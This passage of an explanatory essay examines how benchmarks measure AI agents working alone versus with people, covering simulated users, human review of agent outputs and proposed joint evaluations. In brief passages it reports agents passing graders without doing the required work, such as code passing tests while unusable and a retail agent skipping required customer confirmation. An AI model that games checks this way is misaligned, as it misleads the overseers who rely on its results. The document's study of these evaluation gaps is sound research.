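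Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks alone, and with a person's help it solves 12 of the 40 it failed. On the full set, help raises the score from 60% to 72%, a gain of 12 points. If a benchmark keeps only the 40 tasks the agent failed, the same help raises the score from 0% to 30%, a gain two and a half times as large.

CentaurEval and SWE-bench Verified have opposite biases. OpenAI removed vague tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while CentaurEval's designers added vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented code, and removed the tasks that agents could do alone. Neither set has the mix of tasks that people meet at work, so neither can show how much a person adds on average.

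The designers also made the tasks awkward for people working alone by including repetitive code and unfamiliar programming tools. These choices favour teams, but 62 of the 90 attempts with Copilot still failed. CentaurEval shows that on some tasks a person and an agent do better together than either does alone. Luo and colleagues point out that the set of such tasks depends on the model. They tested the models available in Copilot in July 2025, and a newer agent might solve some of the tasks unaided.

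#### What the pass rate leaves out

The agent looks much stronger when judged by the share of tests passed than by the share of tasks completed. With procedural help, Copilot passed an average of 30.1% of the tests, close to the 33.5% for people working alone, but people completed over six times as many of the tasks, proportionally. The agent could evidently do a good part of the work but rarely got everything in a task right.

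Procedural help alone also raised the number of complete solutions from 3 to 13, so some of the failures in the autonomous runs were not caused by the agent's reasoning. A person who only gets a stalled tool working again raises the team's score, and a better harness might do the same without a person.

### The run that is still missing

The error in a measured gap between two systems depends on how much a person adds to each. CowPilot, HAS-Bench and UpBench each tested several models with the same kind of help, so their results show how far help can move a gap. The selected rows below show the range. A positive error means help narrowed the gap.

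| Source and tasks | Models | Scores alone | Scores with help | Gap alone | Gap with help | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues, web tasks | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B | 48, 4 | 95, 81 | 44 | 14 | 30 |
| Wu and colleagues, coding | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.1, 26.1 | 52.2, 52.2 | 13.0 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, retail | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 34.0, 10.6 | 42.6, 39.4 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 20.2 |
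| Wu and colleagues, research | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.3, 0 | 66.7, 0 | 13.3 | 66.7 | −53.4 |
| Yi and colleagues, freelance jobs | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 | 39.8, 19.6 | 51.2, 33.5 | 20.2 | 17.7 | 2.5 |

Autonomous scores can greatly overstate or understate the gap between two models when they work with a person. In coding, Claude Sonnet 4 caught up with GPT-4.1 once both had a partner. In research, Claude Sonnet 4 fell much further behind with the same partner, because it hardly involved the person. A single correction for all autonomous scores would therefore make some comparisons less accurate.

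In CowPilot, people helping Llama took 4.15 steps per task, while those helping GPT-4o took 1.14, so the gap between the two models narrowed partly because Llama got more help. If both had received the same amount of help, the gap would probably have stayed wider than 14 points.

More importantly, these pairs differ in their models, while a manager choosing between an autonomous agent and a bounded system is comparing designs. To inform that choice, a study must also let a person check and repair the autonomous agent's output. None of the five studies did this.

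CowPilot's figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a person redid every task that GPT-4o failed alone. At the usual human success rate of 89%, the final success rate would be 48% + 0.52 × 89%, or about 94%, almost the same as the 95% achieved with the shared browser. But the person would take about 5.2 steps per task on average (0.52 × 9.93) instead of 1.14. Stepping in during the run would thus mainly save the person effort. The estimate favours the autonomous agent, because it assumes that people can recognise its failures without any extra work and don't find the failed tasks harder than others.

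In CentaurEval, people who worked with Copilot throughout had a success rate of 31%. If Copilot had worked alone first and people had then redone its failures from scratch, the success rate would have been about 19%. They could have done better than 19% by reusing parts of Copilot's failed attempts, which passed some of the tests.

The Magentic-UI evaluation comes closest to the comparison the manager needs. A related autonomous system runs on the same model and scores about the same when both work alone, but only Magentic-UI was tested with the helper. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a similar imbalance, since it compares autonomous systems with one that can adopt an expert's solution.

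The helper with side information raised Magentic-UI's score by 21.6 points. The comparison lacks a run in which the same helper gets Magentic-One's answers and the same amount of time to check and correct them. If the helper corrected 35 of Magentic-One's wrong answers without spoiling any right ones, the two designs would score about the same, while Magentic-UI would lead by nearly 21.6 points if the helper corrected none.

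## Evidence from people using AI at work

Records of ordinary use cover millions of tasks that people wanted done, but they, too, lack a comparison between an autonomous agent and a bounded system, each working with the same helper. Users also choose which tasks to give the system, and nobody repeats those tasks without the user.

### Two hours, 3.5 hours and 19 hours

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone and mostly on software, it was about 2 hours. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 50% point in real use as 3.5 hours in the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, and about 19 hours in Claude.ai, where people chat with it.

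Researchers sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025, most of which ran on Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary by Anthropic (2026). Claude then read each record, estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI, and judged whether the task had succeeded. The researchers grouped the records by type of work and fitted a straight line to the success rates.

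| | METR's tasks | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Companies | Users |
| What counts as an attempt | A whole run with no person | One prompt and one response | A whole conversation |
| Who judges success | Mostly automatic scoring | Claude | Claude |
| 50% success at | About 2 hours | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |

In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, so the trend line crosses 50% within the data. In Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the researchers had to extend the line beyond the data to reach 50%, which makes the 19-hour figure an extrapolation.

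### Why the ratio is not the value of a person

Nineteen hours is more than five times 3.5 hours and more than nine times 2 hours. Part of that difference probably comes from people. Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a long task into short steps and lets the user correct Claude after each one. This has the same effect as the check after step five of a ten-step task, repeated many times.

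But the users also chose the tasks. Suppose Claude can do 30 out of 100 ten-hour tasks. If people give it all 100, it succeeds on 30%. If they recognise 40 of the tasks it would fail and don't assign them, it succeeds on 30 out of 60. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then ten hours, even though nobody helped it with any task. Choosing tasks well is a real skill, but on a benchmark the tester chooses them, not the user.

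Selection also makes the measure hard to track over time. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might show no improvement, because people would bring it harder versions of the same work.

The results also depend on Claude's judgment, which the researchers compared with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. They claim only that their measures point in the right direction. In a conversation, Claude can see how the user reacted, but an API record ends with the response. Even a conversation probably counts as a success if the user says thank you and finds the mistake the next day. Work can pass a check and still be far from usable, as METR found with code that passed its tests.

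The API records are also a poor stand-in for autonomous runs. Each contains a single exchange, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so an unfinished step can count as a failure even if the job later succeeded. Computing tasks also made up a larger share of the API records (52%) than of the conversations (36%), and Claude rated 61% of software conversations as successful, compared with 78% of those about managing everyday life.

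A rough calculation from the overall averages suggests that the ratio is sensitive to errors in how Claude judged success. The average Claude.ai task would have taken a person 3.1 hours, and 67% of tasks succeeded. A straight line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If Claude overestimated the success rate of conversations by 5 points, the line would reach 50% at about 14 hours, and the ratio to the API figure would drop from 5.4 to about 4. If Claude also overestimated the success rate of the API records by 5 points, the API figure would fall to about 2 hours, and the ratio would rise to about 7.

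The API averages don't match the API line. The tasks in the API records would have taken a person 1.7 hours on average, well under the 3.5 hours at which the line reaches 50% success, yet only 49% succeeded. This is probably because the line runs through averages for types of work, so common tasks with low success rates may count for less in the line than in the overall figure.

To find out what the users added, someone would have to rerun a sample of the same tasks with only the user's first message. Even that would somewhat understate what Claude can do alone, because people who expect to follow up write shorter first messages.

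### More practice, and more rounds

The next two Economic Index reports don't revise the 19-hour figure in their main text, but they add evidence about what users contribute. In March, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points when comparing only conversations about the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, the purpose and the country.

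This comparison holds the type of task fixed, which deals with part of the selection problem. The experienced users handed over whole tasks less often and went back and forth with Claude more. They may have learned to do this, but they may also have been more technical from the start, and people who found Claude useless had presumably stopped using it. The comparison also includes only more and less experienced users, so it doesn't measure what happens without a user.

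In the June report, Anthropic found that a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat and office products, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions more often ran on Anthropic's strongest models, but even with the same model, users left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code. The amount of human involvement thus depends partly on how the product is built. Without a measure of the articles' quality, nobody can tell whether the other 12 rounds improved them.

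### Interventions in OpenAI's research

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It also reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

An AI classifier sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed and judged their outcomes. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes remained uncertain. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But in the last six months, over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one human intervention.

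OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. That is plausible, but the figure shows only that people stepped in. Some of them may have been changing details that didn't affect whether the agent succeeded.

Suppose the agents attempted 100 tasks of this length and 60 succeeded, 33 of them with an intervention. If every intervention was necessary, an autonomous benchmark would credit only the other 27 successes, for a score of 27%. If none was necessary, the score would be 60%, and it could be higher if some interventions ruined tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Researchers who knew they couldn't step in would also have written fuller instructions. How much an autonomous benchmark would miss is therefore unknown, but a score of 27% would leave out more than half of the tasks these researchers completed with their agents.

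In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam argues that AI is still far from a self-sustaining loop of improvement. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he bases this partly on OpenAI's data, which he reads as showing that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. The latter essay also describes METR's guess, in a report on Anthropic, that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. The two claims are compatible, because an agent that can't finish long tasks unaided may still save a great deal of time for the researcher who steers it.

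### Teams that do worse than the AI alone

Other research is much less favourable to human involvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They compared each team with either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

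| Results included | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19, too uncertain to rule out zero |
| People did better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI did better than people alone | −0.54 |

On average, the teams did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner working alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly cites this result as showing that teams perform worse on average than either partner alone.

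The overall figure of −0.23 compares the team with whichever partner did better alone. In many experiments that was the person, so the figure doesn't measure what people added to the AI's own result. In the experiments where the AI did better alone, adding a person lowered the result by about half a standard deviation, so scores from testing those systems alone would have overstated how well they performed with people.

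The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before most current agents existed. Typically, the AI recommended an answer and a person made the final decision, for example about whether a review was fake. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something, which is closer to what agents do now. Still, the finding is a concern for bounded systems, because models will do better than their users on more tasks as they improve, and people in the experiments lowered performance on tasks where the AI did better than they did.

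#### A chatbot that knew the answer

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) found an especially large loss. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. Some participants could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

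When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The loss happened during the conversations between participants and models. Participants often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among others.

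But the model alone received a complete, well-written description of the case, which it wouldn't have in practice. At home, only the patient has that information, and a model running autonomously can't get it. The 94.9% is therefore a fair measure of the models' knowledge, but nobody could reach it at home by removing the patient. A system that asked the patient better questions might get closer to it.

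#### Developers who expected to be faster

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Because the trial compared work with and without AI tools, it measures what the AI adds to the person. Chen and colleagues use it as an example of how capability in the laboratory may not carry over to a particular setting.

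The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the average finishing value of its help was below zero. The developers were the people best placed to judge this, yet they had expected to be 24% faster with AI and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. They accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, so much of the time they spent prompting, waiting and reading produced nothing they could use.

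These developers knew their projects very well, so they were fast without AI and had a lot of unwritten knowledge that the tool lacked. The result may not apply to people working on unfamiliar code. The 95% interval was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. AI would probably have helped a lot with those tasks, so the true speed-up may well be larger. A trial that depends on volunteers can therefore have the same selection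 problem as the Economic Index.

### Twelve people and a wrong answer

A person has to notice that something is wrong before they can correct a system. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this step in three 12-person experiments with the bounded system Magentic-UI. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

In the first, participants ran several web tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

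In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers using three different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised only 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps. They recognised 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but took about two minutes longer per answer. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

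The third experiment compared the standard display with a new one that linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's record. Participants got 35 of 48 judgments right (73%) with the standard display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The detailed results are less encouraging. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

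The earlier example of 100 tasks assumed that the person helping A, the autonomous agent, never missed an error. If they caught only 13 out of 24 errors, or 54%, finding one of A's silent failures would take about 28 minutes of checking instead of 15. In 450 minutes, they would rescue about 8 failures instead of 10. The lower detection rate doesn't affect handovers, because the person doesn't have to search for them.

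The experiment could overstate or understate how well people check answers. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web, so many redid the task, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. But they were checking answers to somebody else's questions. People who had set the task themselves might know, for instance, that they live in Washington state and qualify for a resident's price.

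### When a person's check pays off

These results can be combined into a simple test. Suppose a system gets a share s of its tasks right, and a person checks every result. The person catches and repairs a share d of the wrong ones, and spoils a share f of the right ones by rejecting them. Checking raises the number of correct results only if:

(1 − s) × d > s × f

With the standard display in the third experiment, d would be 13/24 if people repaired every error they caught. They rejected two of the 24 correct answers, so f would be 2/24. The two sides are then equal when s, the system's accuracy, is 13/15, or about 87%. A person with these values of d and f would improve the results of a system that is right 60% of the time and worsen those of one that is right 95% of the time. Two rejections are far too few to make 87% a reliable threshold, but the pattern matches what Vaccaro and colleagues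 found when the AI was better than the person.

Finding each error also takes longer when the system is more accurate. A check took just under four minutes on average, which comes to about 18 minutes per error found with a system that is right 60% of the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, it comes to about two hours and 20 minutes, which may be more time than would have been lost to the error.

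The test assumes that the person has no information beyond the system's output. Someone who knows something the system doesn't, such as a preference or a project convention, can contribute no matter how accurate the system is otherwise. In the survey for its June report, Anthropic asked Claude users which of their tasks AI would never be able to do. The most common explanations were that AI lacks the judgment and awareness of context that their work requires, and people with at least 15 years of experience were especially likely to name building trust and managing others. These answers are opinions, but the Economic Index gives some reason to think that chat users can often judge the system's output, because Claude estimated that people could have done the task themselves in 88% of conversations.

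However, people's knowledge helps only if they can convey it to the system without too much time or effort. The patients didn't know which parts of theirs to mention, and METR's developers may have lost more time conveying theirs than they gained. People can answer a question about one missing fact, such as where the family lives, in seconds, but participants took minutes to find the same gap in a finished answer and sometimes missed it. Help can also do harm if it comes too early, as it did in some HAS-Bench tasks.

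## Simulated users in place of people

Benchmarks that allow a second party during a run usually avoid the delays and slips of real people by using simulated users.

Benchmarks use simulated users partly to save money and people's time. Running all 279 customer-service tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) once costs about $40 with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks of this kind. At that pace, people would need more than 40 hours to go through the 279 tasks once.

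Simulated users also make runs easy to repeat, because a simulator can start every conversation afresh, while a person would remember the earlier ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured how reliably an agent solves the same task over repeated attempts. GPT-4o solved more than 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was below 25%. *T1-Bench* (June 2026), a benchmark that covers several kinds of service, still uses a simulated customer and needs no people during a run.

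### A customer made from a brief

In τ-bench, the simulated customer works from hidden instructions. In one case, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

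The agent gets only the shop's policy, tools for reading and changing orders, and the customer's messages. The simulator gets the brief and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a stop marker, and the agent can take at most 30 actions. The harness then checks that the agent returned the bottle, changed nothing else and told the customer both amounts.

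This method works if the brief allows only one correct outcome. If a brief didn't mention how the customer wanted to pay, the simulator might pick a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the grader would reject one of them. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the briefs of tasks that agents rarely solved.

A brief can also include a persona and rules about what to reveal. One persona in τ²-bench is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when the agent asks for it.

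In τ-bench, a simulated customer supplies information and consent, and the agent makes all the changes. A system built to ask questions therefore has someone to answer them. But the grader doesn't check consent, so an agent gets no credit for waiting for the confirmation that the policy requires, and can still pass after issuing a return without that confirmation.

### A customer who holds the phone

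τ²-bench adds technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to do part of the work. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, for example, while the simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing a mock phone. If the agent asks about airplane mode, the simulator checks the phone and reports the result, so it has less to make up. A task succeeds if the phone works at the end, whoever took the last step. Some tasks are solvable only by transferring the customer to a human agent, which makes a handover the right outcome.

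Barres and colleagues also tested the agent without a customer, giving it direct control of the phone and a ticket that described the problem and what would count as success. Adding the customer lowered the reported success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. These figures appear to be percentage points, in which case GPT-4.1 solved about 52% of the tasks alone and 34% by guiding the customer.

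So a second party can lower a score even when that party is trying to help. The formula for the measured gap would put a person's contribution to GPT-4.1 at −18 points here. But the comparison measures the drop from working through somebody else, which a real support agent can't avoid because it can't operate the customer's phone itself. The score from the run without a customer therefore overstates how well the agent would do in a real call.

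Some of the failures had nothing to do with communication. Both models did better when Barres and colleagues gave them the correct sequence of steps in advance, so that they only had to guide the customer through it. The gap between working alone and guiding the customer was 30 to 40 points on tasks that needed few actions and under 20 on longer ones. The smaller gap may be a floor effect, since the models solved almost none of the tasks with more than seven actions when they had to guide a customer.

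### The same tasks with real customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people recruited online. Three separate groups of participants each played the customers in all 165 tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout, and the researchers compared the results with those of 31 language models playing the same customers.

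The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%, 14 points too high. It did worse with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. A simulator could therefore produce the same success rate as people by accident, if its mistakes lowered the rate as much as its helpfulness raised it.

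The human figure may itself be too high. The researchers used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those with good role-play and careful survey answers. This could have removed some confused or careless customers, who are the most likely to make an agent fail. The participants were also acting out someone else's request, with the details in front of them.

Seshadri and colleagues used a smaller set of 18 retail tasks with more varied people. They recruited about 40 participants for each of eight groups and 22 for a ninth, across the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated users.

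This 4.8-point difference is hard to interpret, because the 50.0% follows from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks from each success level between 0% and 100%. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on the tasks it had never solved with the simulator. Some of this increase would probably have appeared in another simulated run, because an agent can fail a solvable task five times by bad luck. Luck is less likely to explain the drop to 39.0% with people on tasks at the 60% level, but each level had only three tasks.

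The averages also hide differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate for the Black speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points across difficulty levels, compared with 11.7 for the white speakers.

An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two laboratories using different simulators could report scores about 9 points apart for identical agents.

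### Which way the distortions push

For a bounded system, the direction of the error depends on what the simulator gets wrong.

A simulator that leaks the solution, as Magentic-UI's helper probably did on some GAIA tasks, inflates the score because the system gets credit for work it didn't do. Volunteering ordinary facts too early also raises scores. In one τ-bench task, a person returning an air purifier wrote fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns, while GPT-4o playing the same customer explained its request in full sentences and finished in three. Early disclosure helps most when the agent wouldn't have asked, so a system built to ask good questions gets a score that is too high and still loses part of its lead over a system that never asks.

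A simulated user's patience and clear writing also inflate the score of a bounded system, because the system depends on the user's replies. Zhou and colleagues found that 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and that GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. A system that asks a dozen questions isn't penalized for them if the user never gets annoyed or gives up. Simulated users aren't always easy to work with, though. In τ²-bench, agents did no better with customers who had no persona than with the retired librarian.

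A simulator that knows the correct result can make user review look more useful than it would be with people. Suppose a bounded system shows its user 20 wrong proposals in 100 tasks. A simulator that catches all 20 can save all 20 tasks. People who catch 54% of errors, as participants did with Magentic-UI's standard display, would save about 11, so the score would be 9 points too high. Simulators can also miss errors, even when their instructions describe what the user wants. In one τ-bench run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp with a particular power source, and the simulator approved the agent's wrong choice without checking its features.

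The simulator's mistakes lower the agent's score. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 200 conversations, and they found simulator errors that made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the phone-support ones (although a caption in the paper reports no such errors for phone support). The risk grows with each reply the simulator gives. If each had a 1% chance of ruining the task, three replies would ruin about 3% of tasks and twelve about 11%.

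Simulated users may make too few mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulators. A system that relies on its users will score too high on a benchmark that understates their mistakes.

When the same model plays the agent and the user, shared blind spots usually lower the score, because the simulated user may approve a mistake that a person with different knowledge would catch. The effect reverses if the model also does the grading, because it may mark the mistake as correct. In HAS-Bench, where GPT-4.1 was both partner and judge, the GPT-4.1 agent gained about twice as much as the average model. This may be because it was talking to and being judged by the same model, or because it was better at using help.

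Prompting doesn't easily remove these distortions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as they intended. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with real customers.

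### What validation would have to show

Zhou and colleagues still defend simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They recommend screening many agents with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. This is sensible, because a simulator can show that an agent ignores answers or gets stuck in loops without anyone having to recruit hundreds of people. Agreement between several simulators makes a result more credible, but the simulators may all be unrealistically patient.

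The human check should test whether the systems rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. Similar average scores are neither sufficient nor necessary, as this invented example shows.

| Who plays the user | Autonomous agent A | Bounded system B | Average | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 60 | 70 | 65 | B by 10 |
| People, if both scores fall equally | 50 | 60 | 55 | B by 10 |
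| People, if the order reverses | 70 | 60 | 65 | A by 10 |

A simulator that overstates both scores by 10 points still picks the right system. One that gets the average exactly right can pick the wrong one. If e_A and e_B are the points by which the simulator overstates each system's team score, then:

Simulated gap − real gap = e_A − e_B

The errors cancel if the simulator distorts both scores equally. That is plausible for two agents that talk to the user in similar ways, but less so when A works alone and B asks questions, waits for approval and hands work over. If A hardly interacts with the user, e_A will be close to zero, while B's score will reflect most of the simulator's distortions. Validation on a group of similar agents would not reveal this problem, so the check with human users has to include both designs.

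Neither study tested whether agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people, because each study's participants used only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators ranked in nearly the same order for realism. But that result compares simulators, so it doesn't show whether an agent that does better with simulated users would also do better with people.

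Such a test is practical when the difference between systems is large. To confirm a 10-point lead with 95% confidence, researchers would need roughly 190 human conversations per system, or about 30 hours of participants' time at the pace Seshadri and colleagues expected. Confirming a 5-point lead would take about 750 conversations per system. Giving both systems the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

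τ-bench's grader is still unreliable when people play the customers. Participants in the larger study thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had marked as failures, and they judged a third of the passes to be failures or only partial successes. Participants couldn't see the database, so some of their judgments may be wrong, but the disagreement is too large to ignore when a ranking depends on a few points.

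The results also don't automatically carry over to other kinds of work. A customer in τ-bench mostly states a request and confirms it, and the simulator's brief can contain everything that matters. A maintainer reviewing a code change draws on years of experience with the project, which is much harder to write down for a simulator. Zhou and colleagues expect that simulated users will need to be compared with people separately in each setting, including coding and research.

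## What a fair benchmark would require

Simulated users can help screen systems, but a comparison between two designs has to include some real people. Researchers have made three main proposals for bringing people into AI evaluation. None was designed to compare an autonomous agent with a bounded system, so it isn't obvious how each would handle that comparison.

### Joint scores

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive one score. According to their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the designer of such a test has to specify who the person is and how much training they get, what the person and the system can see and do, and how scoring works, including any limits on time and computation. The team's performance,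 Y, is then:

Y = f(K, L)

K is computation, in tokens, and L is human time, in minutes. Each system has its own function f. The formula gives the person's score alone when K is zero and the system's autonomous score when L is zero. With K fixed, f equals the team score S(h) in the formula for the measured gap, so centaur evaluations of A and B would supply the terms that autonomous benchmarks leave out.

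The lab also recommends reporting how many correct results each extra minute of human time adds. In the invented example with 100 tasks, the first 450 minutes with B add 36 correct results, or one every 12.5 minutes. The next 900 minutes add only 19, or one about every 47 minutes. With A, each extra result takes 45 minutes throughout. Extra human time therefore adds results much faster with B than with A at first, and slightly more slowly later.

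The proposal leaves some choices open that could make a comparison unfair. One option lets each entrant bring its own person, so a developer with a skilled operator could beat a developer with a better system. Records of the interaction are optional, though they were needed to find out how often Magentic-UI's simulated helper supplied the final answer. The lab is still preparing its own evaluations, so no results yet show how well the method works.

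Systems that use the same amount of human time can also differ in total cost. If a person's time costs $1 a minute, 450 minutes of help costs $450, which an autonomous agent could spend on more attempts or on a second model to review its work. A benchmark that reports both K and L lets readers compare systems at the same total cost.

### Three tiers

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of evaluation. The first would keep standalone benchmarks as a quick, cheap screen for basic capability. The second would use surrogates, such as simulated users, to try out different ways for people and AI to work together. The third would use real participants to test systems close to deployment or to set a baseline in a new field.

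This keeps costs down because few systems would reach the expensive tests. But if the standalone score decides which systems advance, B, with 35 correct results out of 100, could drop out before anyone had tested its handovers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite research by Bansal and others in which maximising an AI system's accuracy alone could make the team less effective, because people found the system harder to predict. A standalone test can reasonably screen a bounded system for basic faults, such as corrupted files, but it shouldn't set a pass mark for end-to-end success. The surrogate tier could also eliminate the wrong system if its simulated users overstate one design's performance more than the other's.

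For a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real GitHub issues under four conditions: a developer alone, an AI system alone, the two working at the same time, and the two working in turn, which is close to a handover. Besides the issues resolved and the time taken, they would measure how often developers were right to accept or override a suggestion, and how well the developers worked without AI before and after the session. This last measure could reveal a harm that success rates miss, since a system might improve results during the session but leave its users less able to check its work later.

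However, all four conditions could use the same AI system, in which case the study would compare ways of working rather than products. To compare system A with system B, a benchmark would need separate runs of each with a person.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Haupt and Brynjolfsson, hope that team scores will lead developers to build AI that complements workers instead of replacing them. That is plausible but untested. A fair comparison is useful either way, because even a manager who wants to employ as few people as possible needs to know which system leaves those people less work.

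### Adding help until the system passes

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation that sets a target success rate, T, and finds the least human involvement an agent needs to reach it.

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it counts as fully autonomous, with the user as an observer.
2. If it falls short, the user helps in a basic way in the next round, for example by approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user also gives feedback and expertise in the round after that. Involvement keeps increasing until the agent reaches T, and the user records every contribution.
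3. The tester uses this record to place the agent at one of the five levels of autonomy.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this could take a lot of time, since placing an agent at the lowest level takes five rounds. With 100 tasks and 30 minutes of human time per run, the four assisted rounds would take 200 hours for one agent. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the tester expects the agent to be, then trying less help if it succeeds and more if it fails. If the tester guesses correctly, two rounds would be enough in most cases.

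A bigger problem is that people learn between rounds. If the same person sees the same tasks again, they may know the answers by the third round, and their "approval" can give the AI system a hint. Using new people or new tasks for each round would prevent this, but then the people's skill or the tasks' difficulty could differ between rounds.

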